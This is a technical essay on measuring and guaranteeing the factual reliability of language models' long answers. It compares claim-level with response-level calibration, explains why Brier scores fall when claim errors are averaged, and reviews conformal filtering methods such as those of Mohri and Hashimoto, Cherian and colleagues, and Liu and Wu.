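OpenAI has changed what it measures for its more recent models. In both the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI uses flagged conversations to measure whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Neither measure is a claim-level rate, so the comparison made for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can't be made for these models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. Astra did substantially better than Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second.

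The chance that a model repeats a flagged error concerns a single claim, one that a user noticed and presumably cared about. Unlike the chance that a response contains any error, it doesn't necessarily rise when the model adds claims on other points. This may be part of why GPT-5.6 Sol improved more on repeating flagged errors than on making any error.

Testing on flagged conversations may also make new models look better than they are. Users flagged these conversations because an earlier model had failed, and some of its failures were due to chance. If GPT-5.5 wrote many of the flagged answers, the test overrepresents questions where GPT-5.5 is unusually weak, so a new model that is no better overall could still score better. OpenAI warns that it expects absolute error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

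## When one level is calibrated and the other is not

Accuracy at the two levels is linked, because a model that makes no false claims gives no flawed answers. Calibration is linked more loosely, since either level can be perfectly calibrated while the other is badly miscalibrated. Two small examples prove this. In both, the response-level confidence is the mean of the claim confidences, and its target is the expected fraction of claims that are true.

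### Errors that cancel within an answer

Suppose every answer contains one claim with confidence 0.90 and one with confidence 0.50, and claims of both kinds are true 70% of the time. Every answer then has a mean confidence of 0.70 and an expected fraction true of 0.70, so confidence is perfectly calibrated at the response level. But the 0.90 claims are overconfident by 0.20 and the 0.50 claims are underconfident by 0.20, so the claim-level ECE is 0.20. The confidences also don't help a reader tell which claim is more likely to be false, since both are equally likely to be true.

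Even if the claims at 0.90 were true 50% of the time and the claims at 0.50 were true 90% of the time, the answers would still be perfectly calibrated. The claim-level ECE would be 0.40 and the AUROC about 0.26, so a reader would do better by trusting the less confident claim. Swapping the confidences of two claims in an answer leaves the mean unchanged, so a test that uses only the mean can't detect the swap.

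### Errors that cancel between answers

For the opposite case, suppose half of a model's answers are about unfamiliar subjects and half are about familiar ones. Every answer has two claims.

| Subject | Claim confidences | How often each is true | Mean confidence | Expected fraction true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 0.60 and 0.60 | 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Familiar | 0.60 and 0.90 | 80% and 90% | 0.75 | 0.85 |

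Two thirds of the claims at 0.60 are about unfamiliar subjects, and 50% of those are true. The other third are about familiar subjects, and 80% of those are true, so 60% of the claims at 0.60 are true overall. Of the claims at 0.90, 90% are true. The pooled claims are therefore perfectly calibrated, but the mean confidence is 0.10 too high for every answer about an unfamiliar subject and 0.10 too low for every answer about a familiar one. The response-level ECE is 0.10, or 0 if the bins are so wide that both kinds of answer fall in the same bin.

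The problem is that the subject affects how often a claim at 0.60 is true, and the confidence doesn't reflect this. All the answers are equally long, so the cause isn't long answers dominating the pool. A reader could partly correct for the problem by looking at the other claim in the answer. A claim at 0.60 is true half the time when the other claim is also at 0.60, and 80% of the time when the other is at 0.90.

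If we estimate the probability that every claim is true by multiplying the claims' confidences, the earlier examples show that either level can be calibrated without the other. The ten claims at 0.90 were calibrated, but their product was wrong when their errors were correlated. For the ten mathematical steps, the product was right only when the individual confidences were wrong.

### Two ways of adding up the same errors

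*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* notes that response-level calibration isn't the sum of claim-level calibrations. The next table shows why. Each cell contains the share of claims that are true minus the confidence, added up over the claims of that kind in one answer.

| Answers | Claims at 0.50 | Claims at 0.60 | Claims at 0.90 | Row total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One claim at 0.90 and one at 0.50 | +0.20 | | −0.20 | 0 |
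| Unfamiliar subject | | −0.20 | | −0.20 |
| Familiar subject | | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

Response-level calibration compares answers with the same mean confidence, so it requires each row to add up to zero. Claim-level calibration compares claims with the same confidence, so it requires each column to add up to zero within each example. The row for 0.90 and 0.50 adds up to zero, although neither of its cells is zero. In the example with two kinds of subject, both columns add up to zero, but the rows don't.

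Both levels are calibrated if every cell is zero. With $\bar c$ for an answer's mean confidence, the condition is

$$P(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = b,\ \bar c = s) = b \quad \text{for every } b \text{ and } s$$

Claims with a confidence of 0.60 must be true 60% of the time in answers with a mean confidence of 0.60, in answers with a mean of 0.75, and so on. This is a form of calibration within groups of answers that have the same mean. If answers differ in length, the condition must also hold for each length. It still doesn't guarantee that the product of the confidences is right, because the claims in a group of answers can be true or false together.

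Someone with enough checked claims could correct the confidences by changing a 0.60 next to another 0.60 to 0.50, and a 0.60 next to a 0.90 to 0.80. The answers' mean confidences would then be 0.50 and 0.85, matching their accuracy. The claims' ECE was already zero, but their Brier score would fall from 0.203 to 0.188, because the new confidences distinguish between claims that were all given 0.60 before.

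Some evidence suggests that models can use this kind of information. In *LoVeC*, a model scores a fixed text sentence by sentence, with its scores for earlier sentences included in the input. Hiding those scores worsened the Brier score from 0.057 to 0.081 for one version of the method and from 0.060 to 0.072 for another. But both versions had learned the task with the earlier scores included, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the change.

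### The same confidences scored twice

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the two levels on real answers. It tests seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families on 500 biographies, 1,140 LongFact questions and 7,917 WildHallu subjects. It reports scores at both levels only for the smallest model in each family, using the mean of the claim confidences as the response-level confidence. All the scores are raw because the paper compares sources of confidence rather than corrections applied afterwards.

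For Llama3-8B on biographies, agreement among sampled answers had an ECE of 0.100 per claim and 0.056 per answer. Its Brier score was 0.178 per claim and 0.033 per answer. The table shows the ECE for all five sources of confidence, averaged over the three models and three sets of questions. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a claim is true.

| Source of the claim confidences | ECE per claim | ECE per answer |
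| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.101 | 0.057 |
| Agreement, counting only answers that mention the claim | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| Self-rating | 0.181 | 0.166 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.228 | 0.128 |
| P(True), claim in context | 0.198 | 0.100 |

Of the 45 pairs behind these averages, 41 have a lower ECE per answer than per claim. The published paper, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, reports in its abstract that models are less well calibrated per claim, and adds in its conclusion that they can appear well calibrated per answer but do poorly per claim.

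The second statement somewhat overstates how well calibrated the answers are. None of the 45 response-level values is below 0.02, while the paper's standard for good calibration is about 0.01. Eleven are below 0.05, compared with two at the claim level, but none of the eleven is for biographies.

Averaged claim confidences also do better than whole-answer scores outside the biographies. The next table gives a like-for-like comparison, again averaged over three models and three sets of questions.

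| | ECE: whole answer | ECE: mean of claims | Rank correlation: whole answer | Rank correlation: mean of claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.268 | 0.128 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Self-rating | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Averaging had the lower ECE in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions were the self-ratings of Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on biographies. The P(True) result is more surprising. Its claim confidences were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.228, yet their average was much better calibrated for the whole answer than the confidence from asking about the answer directly. A low ECE for the average therefore doesn't show that the claim confidences are well calibrated.

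### Why the Brier score almost has to fall

The drop in Brier score from 0.178 to 0.033 looks far more dramatic than the drop in ECE, but most of it is arithmetic. Let $d_i = c_i - y_i$ be the error on claim $i$. The mean error in an answer, $\bar d$, is the same as $\bar c - F$, the gap between the mean confidence and the fraction true. For any answer,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2 = (\bar c - F)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i - \bar d)^2$$

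The left side is the answer's average squared error per claim. The first term on the right is the squared error of the answer as a whole, and the last term can't be negative. So if all answers have the same number of claims, the Brier score per answer can't exceed the Brier score per claim, whatever the confidences are.

A perfectly calibrated model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.80 and makes independent errors has a Brier score per claim of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In an answer with 20 claims, the errors largely cancel, and the Brier score per answer is 0.16/20 = 0.008. The model is calibrated at both levels, yet its score per claim is 20 times its score per answer. If the claims in an answer had a correlation of 0.3, the score per answer would be about 0.054.

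Bad methods get the same help. If a model gives every claim 0.99 and only half are true, its Brier score is 0.49 per claim but about 0.25 per answer with 20 independent claims. The model is overconfident by 0.49 in both cases. Qwen2-7B's self-ratings come fairly close to this on the biographies:

| Source of Qwen2-7B's confidences | ECE per claim | ECE per answer | Brier per claim | Brier per answer |
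| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.167 | 0.032 |
| Agreement, counting only answers that mention the claim | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.200 |
| Self-rating | 0.415 | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.213 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.293 | 0.198 | 0.304 | 0.084 |
| P(True), claim in context | 0.265 | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.058 |

The Brier score of self-rating is nearly halved, while its ECE hardly moves.

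Randomly regrouping the claims into artificial answers would show how much of a drop to expect from averaging alone. The claims within each artificial answer would have no common subject, so their errors would be independent. For Llama3-8B's agreement scores, artificial answers with 20 claims each would have a Brier score of roughly 0.009 to 0.012, depending on how much of the ECE comes from an overall bias. The real answers score 0.033, about three times as high. They benefit less from averaging, presumably because their claims share errors that the confidences don't reflect. If real answers also had about 20 claims, a correlation of around 0.14 between the errors $d_i$ would produce the published score.

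### Why ECE often falls too

No such rule applies to ECE. The example with familiar and unfamiliar subjects had an ECE of 0 per claim and 0.10 per answer, so the 41 lower values do reflect something about the models, mainly how much of the miscalibration runs in opposite directions.

If claims have the same weight at both levels, neither ECE can be lower than the overall bias, which is the difference between the average confidence and the overall share of true claims. When a method is overconfident about nearly every claim, almost no errors cancel in the averaging, so both ECEs are close to the bias. This would explain why the ECE of self-rating barely changed on Qwen2-7B's biographies. When a method is overconfident about some claims and underconfident about others, most of the errors cancel when averaged over a response, so they don't show up in the response-level ECE.

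P(True) seems to be of the second kind, at least on some questions. For claims judged alone, its claim-level ECE and Brier score are within 0.02 of each other in all nine combinations of model and questions, as one would expect if nearly all the confidences were close to 0 or 1. When every confidence is exactly 0 or 1, both measures equal the share of claims that the model misjudges. Suppose 10% of the claims are false but the model gives them a confidence of 1, and 6% are true but it gives them 0. Its claim-level ECE is then 0.16, but its average confidence is only 0.04 too high. Qwen2-7B's actual values on LongFact were 0.161 per claim and 0.049 per answer. This looks like a case where answers are fairly well calibrated because the errors in their claims offset each other.

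Averaging also affects the binning. Answer means are usually closer together than single confidences, so they fall into fewer bins, and errors on different answers can cancel more easily. The choice of bins made little difference, at least for Llama3-8B's agreement scores on biographies. An earlier version of the paper reported an ECE of 0.056 both with bins of equal width and with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

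In the four pairs where the ECE was higher per answer than per claim, the difference was at most 0.009. The confidences may have left out the same kind of information as in the example with two subjects, but unequal answer lengths or noise would explain such small differences just as well.

The paper also finds that the five sources agree more closely about answers than about claims. Averaging probably explains much of this too. Two methods may disagree about whether the chemist won her prize in 1971 and still agree that the model has little information about her.

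### What a fair comparison would need

A Brier score is easier to judge next to the score of a flat forecast, which predicts the true average for every item. About 47.5% of the claims in Llama3-8B's biographies were true, so a flat forecast would score 0.249 per claim. Agreement scored 0.178, a 29% improvement.

At the response level, the flat forecast's Brier score is the variance between answers in the fraction of claims that are true. The paper's tables don't include this variance, but it would be about 0.084 for answers with 20 claims and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts. Agreement's score of 0.033 would then be about 60% lower. The rank correlation of 0.80 between agreement's scores and the fraction true makes an improvement of that size plausible. Agreement may therefore be considerably better at judging biographies than single claims, even when it is compared with the flat forecast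 at each level. Averaging 20 noisy confidences removes much of their noise, so the average is a fairly good measure of how well the model knows the subject.

A fair comparison of ECE would give each answer the same weight at both levels, so that long answers don't count for more at one level than at the other. It would also allow for noise, because the response-level ECE has only one data point per answer. With 500 biographies split evenly into ten bins, and errors as large as those of Llama3-8B's agreement scores, even a perfectly calibrated method would have a measured ECE of about 0.02. The measured 0.056 is clearly above that, but a value of 0.025 would not be. Resampling whole answers would give error bars for both levels and, more usefully, for the difference between them.

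Neither correction would show where errors cancel. To show this, researchers could publish the gaps for each combination of claim confidence and answer mean, as in the table of row and column totals. A method with small gaps in every cell is calibrated at both levels. If the gaps are large but have opposite signs, the method is safe to use for averages but not for highlighting single claims.

Another option is to score each answer on whether all of its claims are true, so that the outcome is yes or no at both levels. The biographies are unsuitable for this because about half of their claims are false. Hardly any long biography would be free of errors, so a method that gave every answer a confidence of 0 would be almost perfectly calibrated. The test would need shorter answers or more accurate models.

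### Later tests at neighbouring levels

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of single claims with whole answers on newer models. The closest follow-up is *LoVeC*, which has the same first author and compares sentences with passages. Llama-3-8B scored the sentences of fixed texts, and the passage score is the average of their scores. The table shows the results for biographies. GRPO and DPO are two ways of training the model to report its confidence, and LUQ is an older method based on agreement among sampled answers. ECE-M is Huang and colleagues' version of ECE for graded correctness.

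| Method | Brier: sentences | Brier: passages | ECE-M: sentences | ECE-M: passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| Untrained model | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.241 | 0.260 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.124 | 0.295 | 0.281 |

The paper reports results for eight methods on three sets of questions, for both sentences and passages. The Brier score was lower for passages in all 24 comparisons, as expected from the arithmetic. ECE-M was lower for passages in 13 and higher in 11. On PopQA, which asks about people, cities, films and companies, the DPO version's ECE-M rose from 0.017 for sentences to 0.055 for passages. The finding that calibration looks better at the coarser level therefore doesn't carry over to these results. However, ECE-M has its own weaknesses, and sentence grades take only 11 values, while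 passage averages take many more.

Averaging over a passage reduced the Brier scores less for sentences than for claims. A sample of 50 WildHallu passages had about six sentences per passage, so independent errors with no overall bias would have reduced the score to about a sixth. The GRPO version's score on WildHallu fell only from 0.057 to 0.033, as would be expected if errors in the same passage had a correlation of about 0.5. Each sentence already combines several claims, so some of the errors cancel before the sentences are averaged.

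Amit and colleagues compare single units with whole lines. A line counts as correct only if it matches the correct line exactly, so both levels have yes-or-no outcomes and no averaging is involved. ECE is similar at the two levels, which fits the suspicion that averaging accounts for much of the gap elsewhere. But this is weak evidence, because a recalibration that works will make ECE low at any level, and because a line is much shorter than an answer.

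Lines had a small advantage in pooled AUROC in DNA translation and a much larger one in the task of listing words from a text. Amit and colleagues don't claim to have a full explanation, but they mention the strict matching by position as a possible one.

The ranking of confidence measures on SALT only partly matched their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition in which each problem has one final answer. Scoring SALT by lines gave the closest match, with a rank correlation of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE, and scoring it by single units gave a weaker one. A confidence measure chosen for its results on final answers may therefore do less well than others on the parts of a long answer.

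## Guarantees for whole answers and for single claims

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that goes back to the 1990s, can supply a rule for deleting doubtful claims that leaves an error in no more than, say, 10% of answers. With such a rule, an editor who needs error-free answers could do without calibrated confidences.

Suppose a commuter has noted how late her train was on 99 days, and the 90th smallest delay was 12 minutes. If day 100 is like the others, its delay is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is at most 12 minutes. This holds whatever the cause or distribution of the delays, as long as the 100 days are exchangeable, which means that any order of the same delays would have been equally likely. A new timetable on day 100 would break this condition.

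### From 99 checked answers to one threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this reasoning to long answers. In place of a delay, each answer has a threshold that it needs, the lowest one that removes all its false claims. With 99 checked answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, the method works like this:

1. Split each of the 99 answers into claims, give every claim a score, and check whether it is true.
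2. For each answer, find the threshold it needs. This is the highest score of any false claim in it, or zero if it has none.
3. Sort the 99 thresholds and take the 90th smallest.
4. In every new answer, delete all claims that score at or below this threshold.
5. Have a language model join the remaining claims into a text without adding anything.

Suppose the chemist was really born in Salzburg and the other claims about her are true. The only false claim is that she was born in Vienna, which has a confidence of 0.80, so removing it requires a threshold of 0.80. That threshold also removes the true claim about her prize, which has a confidence of 0.60. The reader learns that she was born in Austria in 1934 and trained as a chemist.

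For $n$ checked answers and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the method takes the threshold with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If no two answers need the same threshold, then

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P(\text{no false claim remains})\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

An error rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 checked answers, since with fewer the rank would exceed the number of answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's formula keeps claims that score exactly at the threshold, which is safe only if there are no ties. Ties are common because their main score counts how many of five further answers contain the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto break these ties with GPT-4's stated confidence and a little random noise. Deleting the tied claims is also safe, but it may remove more than necessary.

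### Why poor confidences don't break the guarantee

The proof is the same as in the train example. The threshold a new answer needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chosen threshold is high enough in 90% of cases.

This argument uses one number per answer, which already reflects any relation between the answer's errors. Unlike multiplying confidences, conformal prediction doesn't require knowing how the errors are correlated, because errors that occur together in new answers also occurred together in the checked ones.

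The confidences needn't be calibrated either. Squaring them all would square the threshold too, so the same claims would remain. Even random scores satisfy the guarantee, though using them deletes far more true claims.

The method guarantees only that, on average over questions, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. This doesn't mean that each remaining claim has a 90% chance of being true, or that any particular answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors.

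The 90% figure is also an average over the possible sets of 99 checked answers. If someone keeps using the threshold from one set, the long-run share of error-free answers will differ from 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds on 25 answers and tested them on 25 others, and their results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because the test sets were small.

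An answer with no claims left after filtering counts as error-free. In one example, a biography of a Colombian high jumper shrank to an admission of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. If 30% of filtered answers were empty and 10% contained an error, the error rate among the nonempty answers would be about 14%.

### The price in deleted claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore's biographies, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH (competition problems). They checked the claims themselves because they found many errors in crowd workers' verdicts. The table gives approximate results for the score based on five additional answers.

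| Dataset | Error-free before filtering | Error-free after filtering | Claims deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Some of the deleted claims were false, so the answers lost fewer true claims than the last column suggests. But the biographies lost half their claims, and one in five biographies still contained an error.

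A guarantee for whole answers can remove many true claims because an answer fails if even one false claim scores above the threshold. Suppose every answer has $k$ false claims with independent scores. To remove all of them from 90% of answers, the threshold must remove a share $0.9^{1/k}$ of false claims, which is 90% for one false claim per answer, 98% for five and 99% for ten. A threshold that removes 99% of false claims will also remove many true ones unless the scores separate the two almost perfectly. Good ranking therefore matters more here than good calibration, and long answers with many errors are affected most.

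### A guarantee for each kind of question

An average over questions can hide large differences. If a filter leaves an error in 4% of answers about famous chemists and 16% of answers about obscure ones, and people ask about both equally often, the filter meets the 10% limit. But someone who asks only about obscure chemists will get errors in 16% of the answers.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, studied GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They counted a biography as a failure only if more than three false claims remained, because the available scores were so weak that a stricter rule would have left little text.

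Their remedy is to let the threshold depend on features of the question and answer. They fit it by quantile regression, which can be used to estimate the value that 90% of the needed thresholds stay below, given those features. With a small random adjustment at the threshold, the result is

$$P(\text{no false claim remains} \mid \text{question in } G) = 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every chosen group } G$$

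The groups may overlap, but someone has to choose them in advance. Without strong assumptions, a filter can give an exact guarantee for every individual question only by deleting so much that the result is useless. On the biographies, the variable threshold made the failure rate roughly equal at all levels of popularity by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed level vary. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at the 90% level removed nearly the whole answer, but at 63% almost all of it could stay. Their method chooses a level for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports it with the filtered answer. With $p$ for the reported level and $I$ for a range such as 0.70 to 0.75,

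$$P(\text{no false claim remains} \mid p \in I,\ \text{question in } G) = E[p \mid p \in I,\ \text{question in } G]$$

The reported level is therefore a response-level confidence that every claim in the answer, as the reader sees it, is true. It is calibrated within ranges and groups, and it doesn't require multiplying the confidences of individual claims.

They tested this on several thousand medical questions. The reported levels ran from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. By contrast, at a fixed level of 90%, filtering with agreement scores kept only 24% of the claims on average, and filtering with a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. An editor who requires 90% gains little from an answer labelled 63%, but she knows to check it.

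All these percentages depend on the verdicts about which claims were true. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each medical claim, and language models had written many of the reference answers. A true claim that the reference didn't mention could count as false, so the filter may have deleted more than it needed to. The test used the same kind of verdict as the calibration, so it couldn't reveal such mistakes.

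### Both levels on the same biographies

Liu and Wu (2024) studied calibrated claims and filtered answers together in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in Natural Questions. They used each person's entry in Wikidata, a public database, to define 77 overlapping groups by features such as nationality, gender and how much information the entry contains.

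At the claim level, calibration within groups requires that

$$P(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = b,\ \text{subject in } G) = b \quad \text{for every } b \text{ and every group } G$$

Calibration within each group is called multicalibration when the groups can overlap. If fame is one of the grouping features, multicalibration would rule out giving the same confidence to claims about famous and obscure chemists when the two sets of claims differ in accuracy.

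Liu and Wu added groups to two standard corrections, histogram binning and Platt scaling. Histogram binning shifts the confidences in each bin to match the share of true claims, and Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to the verdicts. The group version of histogram binning repeatedly corrects the combination of bin and group that contributes most to the error, while the group version of Platt scaling includes group membership in the regression. The table shows the typical gap between confidence and observed frequency for Llama's agreement scores, calculated as the square root of the published average squared gap.

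| Correction | All claims | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Histogram binning | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Histogram binning with groups | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Platt scaling with groups | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Ordinary Platt scaling looks almost perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but its confidences are typically off by 0.24 in the worst group, people from Europe or the Middle East with sparse Wikidata entries. The five groups that gained most from the versions that use groups all had sparse entries, a pattern similar to the example of the obscure chemist. The Brier score improved much less than the calibration, from 0.152 with ordinary Platt scaling to 0.143 with groups, because knowing a person's group does little to show which claims about them are false.

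For whole biographies, Liu and Wu used conformal prediction with and without groups. Both versions met their targets on the whole set, but without groups, the share of error-free biographies missed the target by an average of as much as 10 percentage points across the groups in some settings. For Mistral's biographies of people with sparse entries, one method missed a 90% target by 6.6 points without groups and 1.2 points with them. Using groups made the results slightly worse for a few other groups and hardly changed the number of claims kept.

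Groups helped less with whole biographies than with single claims. Liu and Wu suggest that this may be because there was less calibration data, since each biography supplies many verdicts on claims but only one value for the threshold it needs. The whole-biography problem may also be inherently harder.

Neither result can replace the other, because calibrated probabilities for single claims don't determine how many biographies are free of errors, and a filter that leaves 90% of biographies error-free doesn't give the probability that a particular claim it keeps is true.

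### When the questions or the model change

Group guarantees also protect against some changes in what people ask. In the example with two kinds of chemist, suppose the share of questions about obscure ones rises from a half to four fifths. The error rate then rises from 10% to 13.6% with a single threshold, but a separate 10% limit for each kind keeps it at 10% for any mix of the two. Cherian and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any reweighting of questions that can be expressed using the chosen features.

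The protection doesn't extend to topics missing from the checked answers, or to harder questions within a group. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a drastic change in the questions could void their guarantee. Such a change is hard to notice. If someone checks 100 recent answers, the observed error rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a rise from 10% to 13.6% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

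Changing the model can have the same effect. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares thresholds for an open model's claims, set using either claims from the same source or the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto annotated. It concludes that the filter isn't robust to such a mismatch. Replacing a model therefore requires checking a new set of answers. For 99 answers with 25 claims each, that means checking nearly 2,500 claims.

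More recent methods try to make the guarantees depend less on one average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the input, and reports better reliability within subgroups. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) targets shifts between subject areas. Both still need checked examples that resemble the new questions in some known way.

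### Steps that rest on other steps

Deleting claims one at a time can leave gaps. Suppose an answer gives the chemist's birth year and the year of her prize, and concludes that she was 36 or 37 when she won. If the filter deletes the birth year, the conclusion may still be true, but a reader can't see where it came from. In mathematics, such a gap can make the rest of a solution unusable. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the filter deletes one of two slopes but keeps the step that sets them equal.

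They call a solution coherently factual if every step follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. To guarantee this, they filter with a dependency graph, which shows which steps rest on which others:

1. GPT-4o draws the graph for each solution.
2. For each possible threshold, the method keeps the steps that pass it, then drops any step that has lost something it rests on, directly or indirectly.
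3. For each checked solution, it finds how far the threshold can be relaxed before the remaining steps contain an error or a gap.
4. It ranks these limits and chooses the threshold for new solutions as before.

At a 10% error rate, at least 90% of filtered solutions are then coherently factual on average. This holds even if GPT-4o draws bad graphs, provided that people judge the filtered solutions directly, though a bad graph may cause more deletions. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues instead calibrated on verdicts about single steps, which assume that the graph is right. On the MATH problems, the resulting thresholds also met their targets when people judged whole filtered solutions. On FELM, a set of word problems, the calibration was less accurate, possibly because some graphs were wrong.

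On GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality and nearly 90% at 85%. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter doesn't check for gaps and, as expected, missed the coherence targets. Running their filter first and then removing steps that had lost their support produced coherent solutions, but it often overshot the target and so deleted more than necessary.

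Coherent fragments were also more useful to the model. GPT-4's error rate on the problems was 28%. When the researchers gave it filtered solutions to complete, with the filters set to a 10% error rate, its error rate fell to 11% with the coherent filter and 17% with the ordinary one. With the filters set to 5%, its error rate was 10% with the coherent filter and 26% with the ordinary one, which may have left too little of the solution to help.

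The method doesn't suit every kind of text. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained cycles, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. GPT-4o also struggled with solutions with many claims.

### Limiting the share of false claims

An editor needs a limit on how many answers contain any false claim, but the student who wants the gist may prefer a limit on the share of false claims among those kept. For one answer, this share is the false discovery proportion (FDP), and its average over answers is the false discovery rate (FDR):

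$$\text{FDP} = \frac{\text{false claims kept}}{\text{claims kept}}, \qquad \text{FDR} = E[\text{FDP}]$$

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is 0 if no claims remain. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a paper on finding unusual model behaviour, credits the definitions to Benjamini and Hochberg (1995). *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies these definitions to the claims in an answer.

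The next table shows three ways that false claims could be spread over 100 filtered answers with ten claims each.

| False claims | Answers with a false claim | FDR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in every answer | 100% | 10% |
| Ten in each of ten answers | 10% | 10% |
| One in each of ten answers | 10% | 1% |

Limiting the percentage of answers that contain any false claim limits the FDR to the same percentage, because an answer's share of false claims can't exceed 100%. The reverse isn't true, because an FDR of 10% is compatible with an error in every answer, as the top row shows.

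The FDR is still a response-level measure. It is the expected fraction of false claims in a filtered answer, with an empty answer counted as having none. It can differ from the share of false claims when the claims from all answers are pooled, because longer answers then count for more.

Controlling the FDR is mathematically harder because deleting more claims can raise the share of the remaining claims that are false. Suppose an answer has a false claim scored 0.90 and true claims scored 0.80 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.60 keeps all three, so one third of the kept claims are false. A threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false one. The simple ranking argument requires that raising the threshold never increases the error, which is true if the error is keeping any false claim but not if it is the share of false claims. *Conformal Policy Control* therefore uses a more general form of conformal prediction.

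Mohri and Hashimoto avoid the difficulty in a variant that allows some errors. For each checked answer, they look for a threshold at and above which the share of true claims stays high enough. For biographies, they required at least 70% of the remaining claims to be true. The guarantee limits how often an answer falls below 70%, whereas the FDR limits the average share of false claims. The variant deleted fewer claims than the strict version, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small.

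The rule that Cherian and colleagues used for biographies, which allows up to three false claims, doesn't have this difficulty, because deleting a claim can never raise the number of false ones. But the rule is much looser for short answers, since three false claims are a tenth of a biography that keeps 30 claims and more than half of one that keeps five.

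## Which level to train, show and act on

Deciding whether to publish an answer, withhold it or pass the question to a stronger model requires one score for the whole answer, while deciding which statements to check, delete or hedge requires a score for each statement.

Suppose a true claim is worth 1 to a reader and a false one is worth −4. Keeping a claim with confidence $c$ is then worth $c - 4(1-c)$ on average, which is positive if $c$ is above 0.80. The claim confidences are enough to decide which claims to keep, because the values of the claims add and, by linearity, correlated errors don't change the average total. In the chemist's answer, the claim about the prize (0.60) should go, keeping the one about Vienna (0.80) makes no difference on average, and the others should stay.

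The editor's losses don't add up across claims in this way. If she loses an hour by publishing an answer with errors, however many it has, and checking the whole text takes ten minutes, she should publish it unchecked only if its all-true probability is above 5/6, or about 0.83. For the chemist's answer, that probability is about 0.39 if the errors are independent, so she should check it. She can use the claim confidences to decide where to start. The claim about the prize has a 0.40 chance of being wrong, and confirming it would raise the all-true probability to 0.65.

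### Accepting, refusing or passing on an answer

Huang and colleagues tested their confidence distributions by using them to decide when to send questions from ASQA and QAMPARI to GPT-4 instead of relying on Llama-2-13b. They kept Llama's answer only if its probability of reaching a chosen grade was above a threshold. Raising the threshold sent more questions to GPT-4, which cost more.

A mean confidence can't replace the distribution here. The mistaken identities and the scattered guesses had the same expected fraction of true claims, but their chances of being at least 80% true were 0.7 and 0.5, respectively.

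For a given number of GPT-4 calls, pairwise self-consistency generally produced the most answers that reached the chosen grade, followed by self-evaluation. A baseline that averaged the similarities between answers did about as badly as choosing questions at random. Part of the reason may be that it treated this average as certain, so the probability of reaching the grade could only be 0 or 1.

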